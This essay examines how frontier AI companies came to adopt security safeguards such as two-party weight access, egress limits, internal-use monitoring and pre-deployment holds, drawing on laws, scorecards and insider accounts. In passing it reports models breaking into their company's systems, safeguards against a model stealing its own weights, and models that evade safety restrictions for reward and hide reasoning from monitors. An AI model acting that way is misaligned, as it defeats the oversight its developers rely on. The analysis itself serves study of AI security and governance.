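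Egress limits are harder to assess. Anthropic seems to have introduced its limits while experts were drafting the EU code, and the final code mentions output limits. Anthropic might have anticipated the requirement, or the drafters might have learned from Anthropic. Both might also have drawn on RAND's 2024 report, which the code and Anthropic's policy name as guidance.

Anthropic's 24-hour hold on internal use appeared by April 2026, a little over three months after SB 53 took effect. The law may have prompted Anthropic to review what it did before giving a model to its staff, but Anthropic could have complied by honestly describing its old practice, which included no hold. At most, SB 53 explains why Anthropic looked at the issue when it did.

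The hardest coincidence to interpret is that the European Commission gained its power to fine AI developers on 2 August 2026, five days before OpenAI announced its first restrictions on Astra. Those fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, which could justify a lot of monitoring, unlike California's limit of $1 million per violation.

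Even so, the EU is unlikely to be the main cause of what OpenAI did that month. The duties it imposed had applied for a year, and the code does not call for a pause in training or for monitoring on the scale that OpenAI introduced. The legal deadline should also have affected Anthropic, which had signed the same code and faced the same date, but Anthropic saw no need to pause training in August.

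European officials may have had more influence in private. The European Commission reports that its AI Office held technical discussions with developers during the year before enforcement to improve how developers assess and reduce risks. If an official persuaded a company to restrict access to its weights, neither side would necessarily have announced it. Texts and dates alone could therefore understate the effect of government pressure.

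Stronger laws could explain more of companies' adoption of safeguards in future. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

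### From company practice to law

Companies also influence lawmakers. The legislatures of California and New York noted in their findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's policy both credit METR with the original idea for these frameworks. California made them a legal duty two years after companies first adopted them.

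Companies helped inspire the rules but also helped weaken them. Besides removing the public reports on internal use, California's legislators dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million in response to opposition. Anthropic supported the bill, while several business and technology groups opposed it. OpenAI later endorsed the states' shared template as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

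Researchers with commercial security experience could have had a large effect through the EU code. If one of them got a limit on output rates into the code, it would affect every signatory that trains the most advanced models, rather than just the researcher's employer. If the drafters listened because of the researcher's commercial work, that work would have led companies to adopt the safeguard through regulation.

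Those publicly credited with these texts don't fit that description well. Three advocacy organisations sponsored SB 53: Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In Europe, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio chaired the working group on technical safeguards. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission chose the chairs and vice-chairs partly for their independence, including having no financial interests. That criterion would probably have excluded the founder of an AI security company.

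Hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society also took part, though, and the chairs held workshops with AI developers. Much of the security list is ordinary corporate practice, such as filtering suspicious emails and keeping guests off the office network. Experience from commercial security work clearly reached the code through these measures, but companies were already paying for them. No public record connects the less ordinary items, such as output limits or protection against a model stealing its own weights, with anyone whose standing came from commercial security work.

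The consultation files might settle the matter. The Commission received 427 submissions before drafting began, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Comparing them with the final list of measures would show who asked for each one, and whether any of those people were listened to because of their work securing commercial products.

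## Comparing companies

Several AI companies face the same laws in California and Europe, yet their safeguards differ, so the law can't be the whole explanation. If the influence claim helps explain the difference, companies with more safety researchers in commercial security jobs should adopt catastrophe-specific measures earlier than similar companies with fewer. Testing this requires adoption dates and staff numbers, but companies publish only some of the dates and almost none of the staff numbers.

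### Promises at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Z.ai

Google DeepMind published its first safety framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times. The current version matches security levels on RAND's scale to dangerous capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report that grades AI companies. Google DeepMind recommends slightly more than SL2 for models that could give substantial help with weapons, hacking or manipulation. It recommends SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it.

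These recommendations refer to RAND's general goals, not its specific measures, so SL3 at Google doesn't necessarily include approval by a second person. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also allows the company to accept a lower level that matches the security others apply to similar models.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in September that Google DeepMind had extended its safety reviews to large internal rollouts of models past certain thresholds. The 2026 version of its safety framework requires safeguards on internal use only when the use is high-risk and the danger comes from misalignment or from the model's ability to do AI research. If the danger is that somebody could use the model to build a weapon, Google DeepMind has to protect the weights but needs no special safeguards on staff use. The company has also gradually dropped its promise to pause. In the first version,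 it said it would put development or deployment on hold if its safeguards weren't ready. In the second, it said it might, and it left pausing out of later versions.

Meta's framework of April 2026 is stricter than the previous one in some ways and looser in others. Meta added loss of control as a risk and promised to regularly assess catastrophic risk from internal use, partly through monitoring, and to send summaries to the authorities where appropriate. California's law had required nearly the same assessments and summaries since January, so it is a better explanation for these promises than the influence of anyone inside Meta. The previous framework required Meta to stop developing a model that reached the most dangerous level, but the new one allows development to continue with mitigations.

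xAI's framework dates from August 2025. It covers misuse that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it sets numerical limits for some test results. But the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking those limits to decisions about releasing a model. It also found no public plan for monitoring internal use and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

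The Chinese developer Z.ai has published no framework, but it answered the institute's survey. It said it logs all internal use for at least 30 days, analyses every interaction for abnormal activity, and monitors outputs live so that software can edit suspicious ones. It also has formal risk management for internal use, with looser requirements than for public releases.

In the table below, "not disclosed" means that the information does not appear in the scorecards or company statements discussed so far. The company may still have the safeguard.

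| Measure | Company | First promise | Implementation reported | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party access | Anthropic | July 2023 | May 2025 | Early design of the wider programme |
| Two-party access | OpenAI | Not disclosed | May 2026, for unreleased weights | Not disclosed |
| Two-party access | Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Z.ai | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Egress limits | Anthropic | Not disclosed | May 2025, in preliminary form | Early design of the wider programme |
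| Egress limits | OpenAI | 2025, under the EU code | May 2026, for related limits | Not disclosed |
| Egress limits | Google DeepMind, xAI | 2025, under the EU code | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Egress limits | Meta, Z.ai | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Monitoring of internal use | Anthropic | By February 2026 | Partly, by April 2026 | Not disclosed |
| Monitoring of internal use | OpenAI | Not disclosed | By June 2026, expanded in August | METR and Redwood Research, July to August 2026 |
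| Monitoring of internal use | Google DeepMind | By April 2026, if the risk requires it | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Monitoring of internal use | Meta | April 2026, as part of risk assessment | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Monitoring of internal use | xAI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Monitoring of internal use | Z.ai | Not disclosed | By June 2026, in a survey answer | Not disclosed |
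| Safety review before internal use | Anthropic | Not disclosed | April 2026 | Not disclosed |
| Safety review before internal use | OpenAI | April 2025, for major internal agents | November 2026 | Not disclosed |
| Safety review before internal use | Google DeepMind | September 2025, for large rollouts past a threshold | By June 2026, as far as required | Not disclosed |
| Safety review before internal use | Meta, xAI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
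| Safety review before internal use | Z.ai | Not disclosed | By June 2026, in a survey answer | Not disclosed |

Some of these entries make the companies' safeguards look stronger than the evidence shows. Signing the EU code is a weak promise of egress limits because the code allows substitutes. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had fully implemented everything required by its framework and by the risks it had detected. A company that had detected no high-risk internal use could truthfully give that answer without having reviewed any models.

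OpenAI's date for internal review is early because its April 2025 framework covers major AI agents even if only staff will use them. But OpenAI told the institute that outside safety tests of the model finished only after broad internal use had begun.

Which company leads depends on the measure. Anthropic was first to report two-party access and egress limits. OpenAI was first to promise a review before internal use, but Anthropic was first to describe one in operation.

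The gaps in the table are also misleading. Two-party control is common at major technology companies, so Google probably applies some form of it to its model weights. If so, Google's entry lacks the most ordinary safeguard in the table because Google hasn't disclosed it.

### What the scorecards measure

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and three other companies made voluntary promises to the White House, including one to protect unreleased model weights. Nine more companies signed later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

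Three questions covered whether a company stores its model weights securely, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft scored 67%, Google and Amazon 33%, and Meta zero. xAI had not signed. The abstract gives an average of 17% across the 16 companies, while the detailed results give 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in one place and 100% in another.

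Companies did much better overall, averaging 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Meta 67%, so weight security was unusually weak even among the leaders.

The scores depend heavily on companies' wording. Anthropic earned the point for secure storage partly because it had said it was implementing two-party control. It missed the point for limited access because it hadn't specifically stated in its policy that its access controls covered the weights. But two-party control also limits access, so another reader might have awarded both points.

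Google got its single point for a general statement about access controls. It got none for secure storage because it had published nothing about how it protected the weights of its Gemini models. Meta's zero is also hard to interpret, because the researchers assessed Llama 3.3, whose weights Meta gives away.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company would weaken its weight security by revealing everything about it. They still think most companies could say more without harm, since at least one company had met each of the three criteria publicly.

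The Future of Life Institute's index is broader and more recent. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so it does not cover anything that followed the Hugging Face incident. Seven experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, with no fixed weights for the indicators. Anthropic received a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3), OpenAI a C (2.28), Google DeepMind a C (2.01), Meta a D+ (1.32), Z.ai a D- (0.88) and xAI an F (0.65).

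Internal monitoring is one of four indicators in the index's existential safety category. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ in that category, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed. The index doesn't assess how companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. The institute also has to assume that official company reports are truthful.

Changes in rank since the previous edition suggest how much disclosure matters. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework, even though the framework dropped the rule about stopping development. xAI, which didn't answer the survey for the new edition, fell from fourth to seventh. That may not be the main reason it fell, since the institute also found large gaps in xAI's testing for dangerous capabilities.

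### Testing controls directly

A scorecard based on companies' practice would require someone to test their controls. RAND's SL3 framework, published on 25 August 2026, could provide the list of controls to test. RAND chose the framework's 262 controls to block 31 highly feasible attack routes open to organised criminals and insiders.

An auditor could test each control on every system that holds a model's weights. To test two-party access, the auditor would request the weights without a second person's approval and check whether the system blocked the request. The auditor would then report how many controls work and how many attack routes remain open.

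The two numbers can differ. Suppose 250 of the 262 controls work, or 95%, and the 12 failures leave three of the 31 routes open. The company has then blocked 90% of the routes, but a competent thief needs only one of the three left open. The auditor could publish these totals and the audit date without revealing which controls had failed, which would avoid much of the conflict between openness and security.

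No AI company appears to have announced adopting the framework, but this is only weak evidence that companies aren't interested. Even by RAND's fastest estimate, a company that started from nothing on the day of publication would not finish until late February 2027. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary written before RAND published the list, put the security of frontier companies at roughly SL3. If that is right, they may already have many of the controls.

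Even a perfect result on an SL3 audit would be weak evidence that standing leads to safeguards, because Ladish expected ordinary incentives to take companies about that far. The auditor would also have to check safeguards that go further beyond commercial need, such as a hardware limit on output, which is an SL4 measure, and a wait between completing a model and letting staff use it. For the wait, the auditor would record the number of days and any occasions when managers cut it short.

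### Other explanations for a pattern

Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic has more safety researchers in commercial security jobs than OpenAI, but suppose it does. These are the only two companies with reported dates for two-party access, and Anthropic's is earlier, as the claim predicts. Chance alone would produce this order half the time. If this order has a probability of 0.8 when the claim is true, the likelihood ratio is 1.6, and the probability of conversion rises from 25% to 35%.

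Dates for all six companies would protect much better against coincidence, because chance would produce a perfect match only once in 720 attempts. They would not rule out the possibility that leaders' beliefs could drive both hiring and safeguards.

Leaders' concern about catastrophe can affect both how many safety researchers a company puts into product security and how soon it adopts safeguards. In a hypothetical group of six companies, three have leaders who worry about catastrophe. Those three each put 20 safety researchers into product security and adopt a costly safeguard within a year, while the other three each put in five and take three years. The companies with more researchers would adopt the safeguard at least two years sooner even if the researchers had no influence. An analyst could compare only companies whose leaders hold similar views, but with six companies that leaves two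 or three in each group.

Differences in disclosure can create a similar illusion. Researchers who worry about catastrophe may also press their employers to publish more about safety. Suppose all six companies have two-party access, but the three with many such researchers each have an 80% chance of disclosing it and the other three each have a 20% chance. On average, outsiders would see four times as many adopters in the first group.

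The companies also watch one another, so they are not six independent cases. Google DeepMind can judge whether its security is adequate by comparing it with that of other developers, and OpenAI's framework allows it to relax a safeguard, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection.

Influence can also spread between companies. The 2024 report that set out RAND's scale, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, had a co-author from Irregular, then called Pattern Labs. Google DeepMind uses that scale in its framework. If experience from commercial security work improved the report, every company that relies on the scale may have benefited. A comparison between companies would miss this effect because it would look only for differences.

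### Staffing data

The institute asked companies in its survey how many technical staff work mainly on AI safety research. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. Z.ai also reports extensive internal monitoring, which is roughly what we would expect if the influence claim were true. But it gave no dates, the team may have built the monitoring as part of its ordinary job, and nobody outside the company knows whether the team's members worry about catastrophe.

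Paper counts are a poor substitute for staff numbers. The institute counted 46 technical safety papers from Anthropic between 2023 and May 2026, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta, and none from xAI or Z.ai. These counts partly reflect the size of research teams but are very weak evidence of who secures the products. Anthropic's figure for the share of its employees in security and related work is a better measure, but it doesn't show why they took those jobs.

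A proper test would need figures for each quarter since 2023, covering:

- the number of people in product security, access control and agent monitoring
- how many of them had worked on catastrophic risk before, or say in an anonymous survey that it is why they took the job
- their seniority, and the date when they first had a say in decisions about internal models
- arrivals, departures and transfers between teams

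The analyst would also have to decide in advance whether "more" safety researchers means a larger number or a larger share of the security staff. A company with 10 among 200 security staff has more than a company with six among 30, but its share is only 5%, compared with 20% at the second company. If influence depends mainly on one senior person, neither the number nor the share will measure it.

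Changes over time would be more informative than a single ranking. Suppose two similar companies each have one of the four measures in the table, and one of them moves eight safety researchers into product security while the other moves none. Eighteen months later, the first company has three measures and the second has two. The difference of one measure is a rough estimate of the effect of moving the researchers, provided that other factors, such as leaders' views and the incidents each company suffered, did not change differently at the two companies.

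The institute could add such questions to its survey, but companies might not answer them. In 2026, four of the nine companies ignored the survey, and four of the five that responded gave no headcount for their safety teams.

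## What insiders say about getting safeguards adopted

People who have worked at AI companies can describe what staffing figures and policies leave out, such as who asked for a safeguard and who refused it. But most of the well-known insiders who have given accounts are researchers or policy advisers. Their accounts are therefore better evidence of how companies treat requests for costly safety measures in general than of whether a record in commercial security helps someone get those measures adopted.

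### The 20% pledge at OpenAI

In mid-2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its new superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led the team with the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

Palazzolo reports in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name Again* that Leike said OpenAI's leaders had given his team too few resources and too little say over the company's work. Disagreements over this had pushed Leike to a "breaking point". Altman responded by thanking him for his contributions.

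Others supported Leike's account. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to people familiar with the team's work, OpenAI never delivered that computing power. Quartz adds that leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for the chips that train and run models. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker in 2026 put the team's actual share at about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. That is at most a tenth of the promised 20%, and between the 3% that Shlegeris imagined for ten worried employees and Shah's guess of 0.3%.

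Most of these sources are anonymous, and some may have been on the losing side of the argument. But Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the team, said under his own name that OpenAI had decided not to keep the commitment. He added that the company had used the pledge to recruit many people. It seems safe to conclude that OpenAI broke its promise.

The superalignment team had no commercial record, so its failure does not directly test whether such a record helps. It does show that seniority is not always enough. Few employees have more standing than a co-founder and chief scientist, though Sutskever presumably lost much of his in November 2023, when he took part in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. A security engineer would probably have stayed out of that fight, but would also have started with much less influence. A fifth of a company's computing power is also a much larger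 request than a two-party rule or a short hold on internal use, so a refusal is weak evidence about how companies would respond to less demanding safeguards.

### Aschenbrenner's security memo

Aschenbrenner also pressed for better security at OpenAI. In June 2024, two months after the company fired him, he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel his account of what happened. He said he had written an internal memo in 2023 calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. The colleagues and leaders who read it mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, after a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, who apparently pressed the leaders about security. The leaders were unhappy that he had gone to the board, and human resources gave him an official warning.

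OpenAI told its staff that it had fired Aschenbrenner for leaking. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He also said that sharing documents this way was normal at the time, and that OpenAI told him the security memo was the reason it was firing him instead of giving him a warning.

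OpenAI disputes this. A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said that the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns but that they "did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a syndicated New York Times report. She also said that the company disagreed with many of his later claims. The report describes how a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stole details about its technology. CryptoSlate also quotes Bourgeois as saying that OpenAI dealt with the incident and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined. But the incident he described happened after he joined and wrote the memo. Either Bourgeois and Aschenbrenner were talking about different incidents or one of them has the order of events wrong.

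Aschenbrenner has an interest in his version being believed. Soon after leaving OpenAI, he published a long essay on the coming of advanced AI, which stressed competition with China, and started a hedge fund based on its ideas. The fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025). A reputation for having been right about security would help the fund. But he also told Patel that he had given up close to $1 million of equity because he would not sign the confidentiality agreement that came with it.

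The dismissal has other possible explanations. Woo and Palazzolo, who reported it at the time, described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever. Aschenbrenner was also one of the few employees who had not signed a letter supporting Altman during the board crisis. Some colleagues remembered him as abrasive, and he accepts that he was not always diplomatic about security.

The memo's results matter more for the influence claim. It got board members to question OpenAI's leaders, but it isn't clear that any safeguard followed. A respected security engineer might have got further with the same memo, but there is little sign that anybody at OpenAI was getting much further at the time. The employees who told Reuters about years of neglected security warnings were describing the same period. Zvi, in *OpenAI #8*, thought that the company was treating any concern an employee raised as a threat. If so,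 employees who pressed for a safeguard would have lost standing even when the request failed.

### OpenAI since 2024

The case for expensive security was weaker in 2024 than it is now. That June, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the New York Times that it would probably not be hugely harmful if somebody else got hold of the company's latest technology. Eleven months later, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest model needed ASL-3 protections.

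OpenAI has also become more willing to give up speed and computing power for safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work on models in August 2026, days after Anthropic insisted that it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI's monitoring needs roughly 20% extra computing, which is different from the 20% of the whole company's computing power that it promised in 2023.

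It is less clear whether an employee who took a security memo to the board today would do better than Aschenbrenner. According to Tech Brew's summary, The New Yorker described a board filled with Altman's allies, but the board has since added Christiano, who openly warns of catastrophe. The people who left in 2024 may have made some of their former colleagues more receptive. But OpenAI made its largest changes more than two years later, within weeks of a break-in by its own models, so the incident explains them much better than delayed influence from the dissenters does.

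### What drove security work at Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky has described in more detail how safeguards came about at Anthropic. He helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy, and led the rewrite that produced version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a personal essay published with the new version, he says the old policy "galvanized a concerted effort" to reach the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic built up its security capacity faster, focused more on model weights, and worked harder on egress limits.

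He gives the most detail about the protections against jailbreaks, which he thinks would have been weaker without something like the policy. Engineers had to build filters into customer-facing systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints about blocked requests, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and get the other companies that host Claude to use the same filters. Many of them were busy and had their own views about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with many departments to coordinate the work.

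This suggests a limit to what an engineer's personal standing can do. A trusted security engineer may persuade one manager to support a safeguard, but a safeguard that affects ten teams needs the cooperation of ten managers, some of whom have never worked with that engineer. A published goal applies to all of them. Karnofsky also noticed that having a published goal helped keep safeguards in place. When somebody proposed weakening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next public report.

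He is less sure that Anthropic chose the right security goals. He considers egress limits a reasonable bet but worries that the focus on them and on model weights led the company to neglect "unsexy" improvements that protect against many kinds of attack. Hobbhahn warned that paying customers would pull safety people away from catastrophic risks. At Anthropic, a measure against catastrophe may instead have taken effort away from ordinary security. If so, security staff there had little need to earn credit on ordinary problems before working on catastrophic ones.

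The essay also helps explain why Anthropic excluded many insiders from the ASL-3 standard shortly before activating it. Karnofsky writes that staff disagreed about the goal. Some thought the company was trying to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others had a lower standard in mind. He thinks the higher standard was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably meets the lower one even without egress limits. His account is consistent with Anthropic having narrowed the standard because it could not meet the broader one in time. It also suggests that egress limits may have gone beyond what the company immediately needed.

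The same method stopped working for the next levels of security. Protection against state-backed attackers seemed so far out of reach that the earlier urgency disappeared. Karnofsky also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed the thresholds requiring this protection, because Anthropic might have had to pause if they had. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements as a result. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists this perverse incentive among Anthropic's justifications for the new version.

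Karnofsky has several incentives that could bias his account. He helped invent these policies, so he may give them too much credit, and he was arguing for a new version, so he may exaggerate the faults of the old one. A reader of the original post pointed out that he also has a financial interest in Anthropic through his wife. His admission that he overemphasised the security of model weights is more credible because it doesn't serve his interests.

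He does not say who first suggested egress limits, which remain the best candidate for conversion at Anthropic, but his account makes conversion somewhat less likely. If there were a 50% chance that he would credit the policy when the standing of security staff had been decisive, and an 80% chance when it hadn't, his essay would lower the probability of conversion from 25% to 17%. The change is small because somebody in his role would probably credit the policy in either case.

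Employees do matter in Karnofsky's account, though. He now expects progress to start at companies with "truly bought-in employees", who carry out a policy in its intended spirit and so put pressure on other companies to follow. These employees could well include people who secure products, but their contribution is commitment to the policy's aims. Karnofsky doesn't say they must first earn trust through commercial work.

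The comments under the essay give a reason to be careful with what employees say about a safeguard's future. One commenter said Anthropic staff had told them more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. Karnofsky replied that he couldn't recall hearing such promises. The staff may have been sincere, but they could not stop Anthropic from dropping the commitment to pause.

### Doubts about unreleased models

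On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, these people worried mainly that reinforcement learning can teach a model to get round safety restrictions to earn rewards, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

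IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson replied that a model is not safe just because only staff can use it. The spokesperson also said Anthropic might delay or withhold releases at its own expense. OpenAI also replied, pointing to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Some employees told Axios they feared executives would put profits before safety.

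Anthropic is right that a company that cancels a release but lets its staff keep using the model still risks a rogue deployment inside the company. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would make internal controls more important.

Two dozen people are a small fraction of the thousands who work at the two companies, and those who talk to journalists are probably more worried than average. Still, with this many sources, the concern is hard to dismiss as the view of a few discontented researchers. Employee concern may also explain some of the recent safeguards, even if security staff played no part in them. When a large part of the workforce is alarmed, executives have to worry about resignations and leaks, and they hear the same request from many parts of the company.

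The alarm seems to come mostly from what the models do. Commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the companies began to change in June, as they saw more capable and persistent models in internal tests. This is only one person's impression, but it fits Shlegeris's advice to persuade developers with evidence of the risk.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

No security engineer among these witnesses describes winning or losing an argument over a costly safeguard. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security when the New York Times interviewed him in 2024, comes closest. He said that the company had started investing in security "years before ChatGPT" and was still learning about the risks. A head of security can hardly tell a newspaper that managers refused an important protection, so his comments reveal little about what he had asked for. The OpenAI security engineer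 who discussed offline training in September 2026 explained why it was difficult but did not say who had argued for it.

Those who leave and those who stay both have reasons to misjudge how much influence insiders have. Somebody who stays, perhaps with valuable shares, would like to believe that staying does some good, while somebody who resigned in protest will find it easier to believe that nobody could have changed the company from within. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic over three years, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said the two companies were more focused on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

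Witnesses' statements that go against these tendencies deserve extra weight. Goldman (2024) reports that when Leike resigned, he told OpenAI's remaining employees he believed they could make the cultural change the company needed. He may have meant this more as encouragement than as a forecast, but someone who had concluded that insiders were powerless would be unlikely to say it.

Confidentiality agreements also make it harder to estimate from public accounts how often employees get safeguards adopted. Suppose 100 employees ask for costly safeguards and half succeed. Ten of those who succeeded later leave, as do 30 of those who failed. If half of those who leave and a tenth of those who stay speak publicly, outsiders hear of nine successes and 17 failures, a success rate of 35%. Now suppose an agreement forbids criticism, so that only a tenth of the leavers who failed speak. Outsiders then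 hear of nine successes and five failures, a rate of 64%. The true rate is 50% in both cases, but outsiders who don't know who has signed what can't tell whether the rate they hear is too high or too low.

In June 2024, current and former OpenAI staff called for stronger whistleblower rights and said that many of them feared retaliation, as Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports. Employees have gained some protection since then. Anthropic has a policy against retaliation for reporting breaches of its scaling policy, which a copy of its policy page on Longterm Wiki dates to December 2025, and California's SB 53 protects some reports to the authorities. But an engineer whose managers turned down a sensible proposal has usually not witnessed a breach, and so has nothing to report under either rule.

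An anonymous survey of security staff who have changed employers could get around part of this problem. Respondents could describe the last costly safeguard they requested, whether managers agreed, and whether their own earlier work on products came up in the discussion. They could answer without revealing how the company protects its weights.
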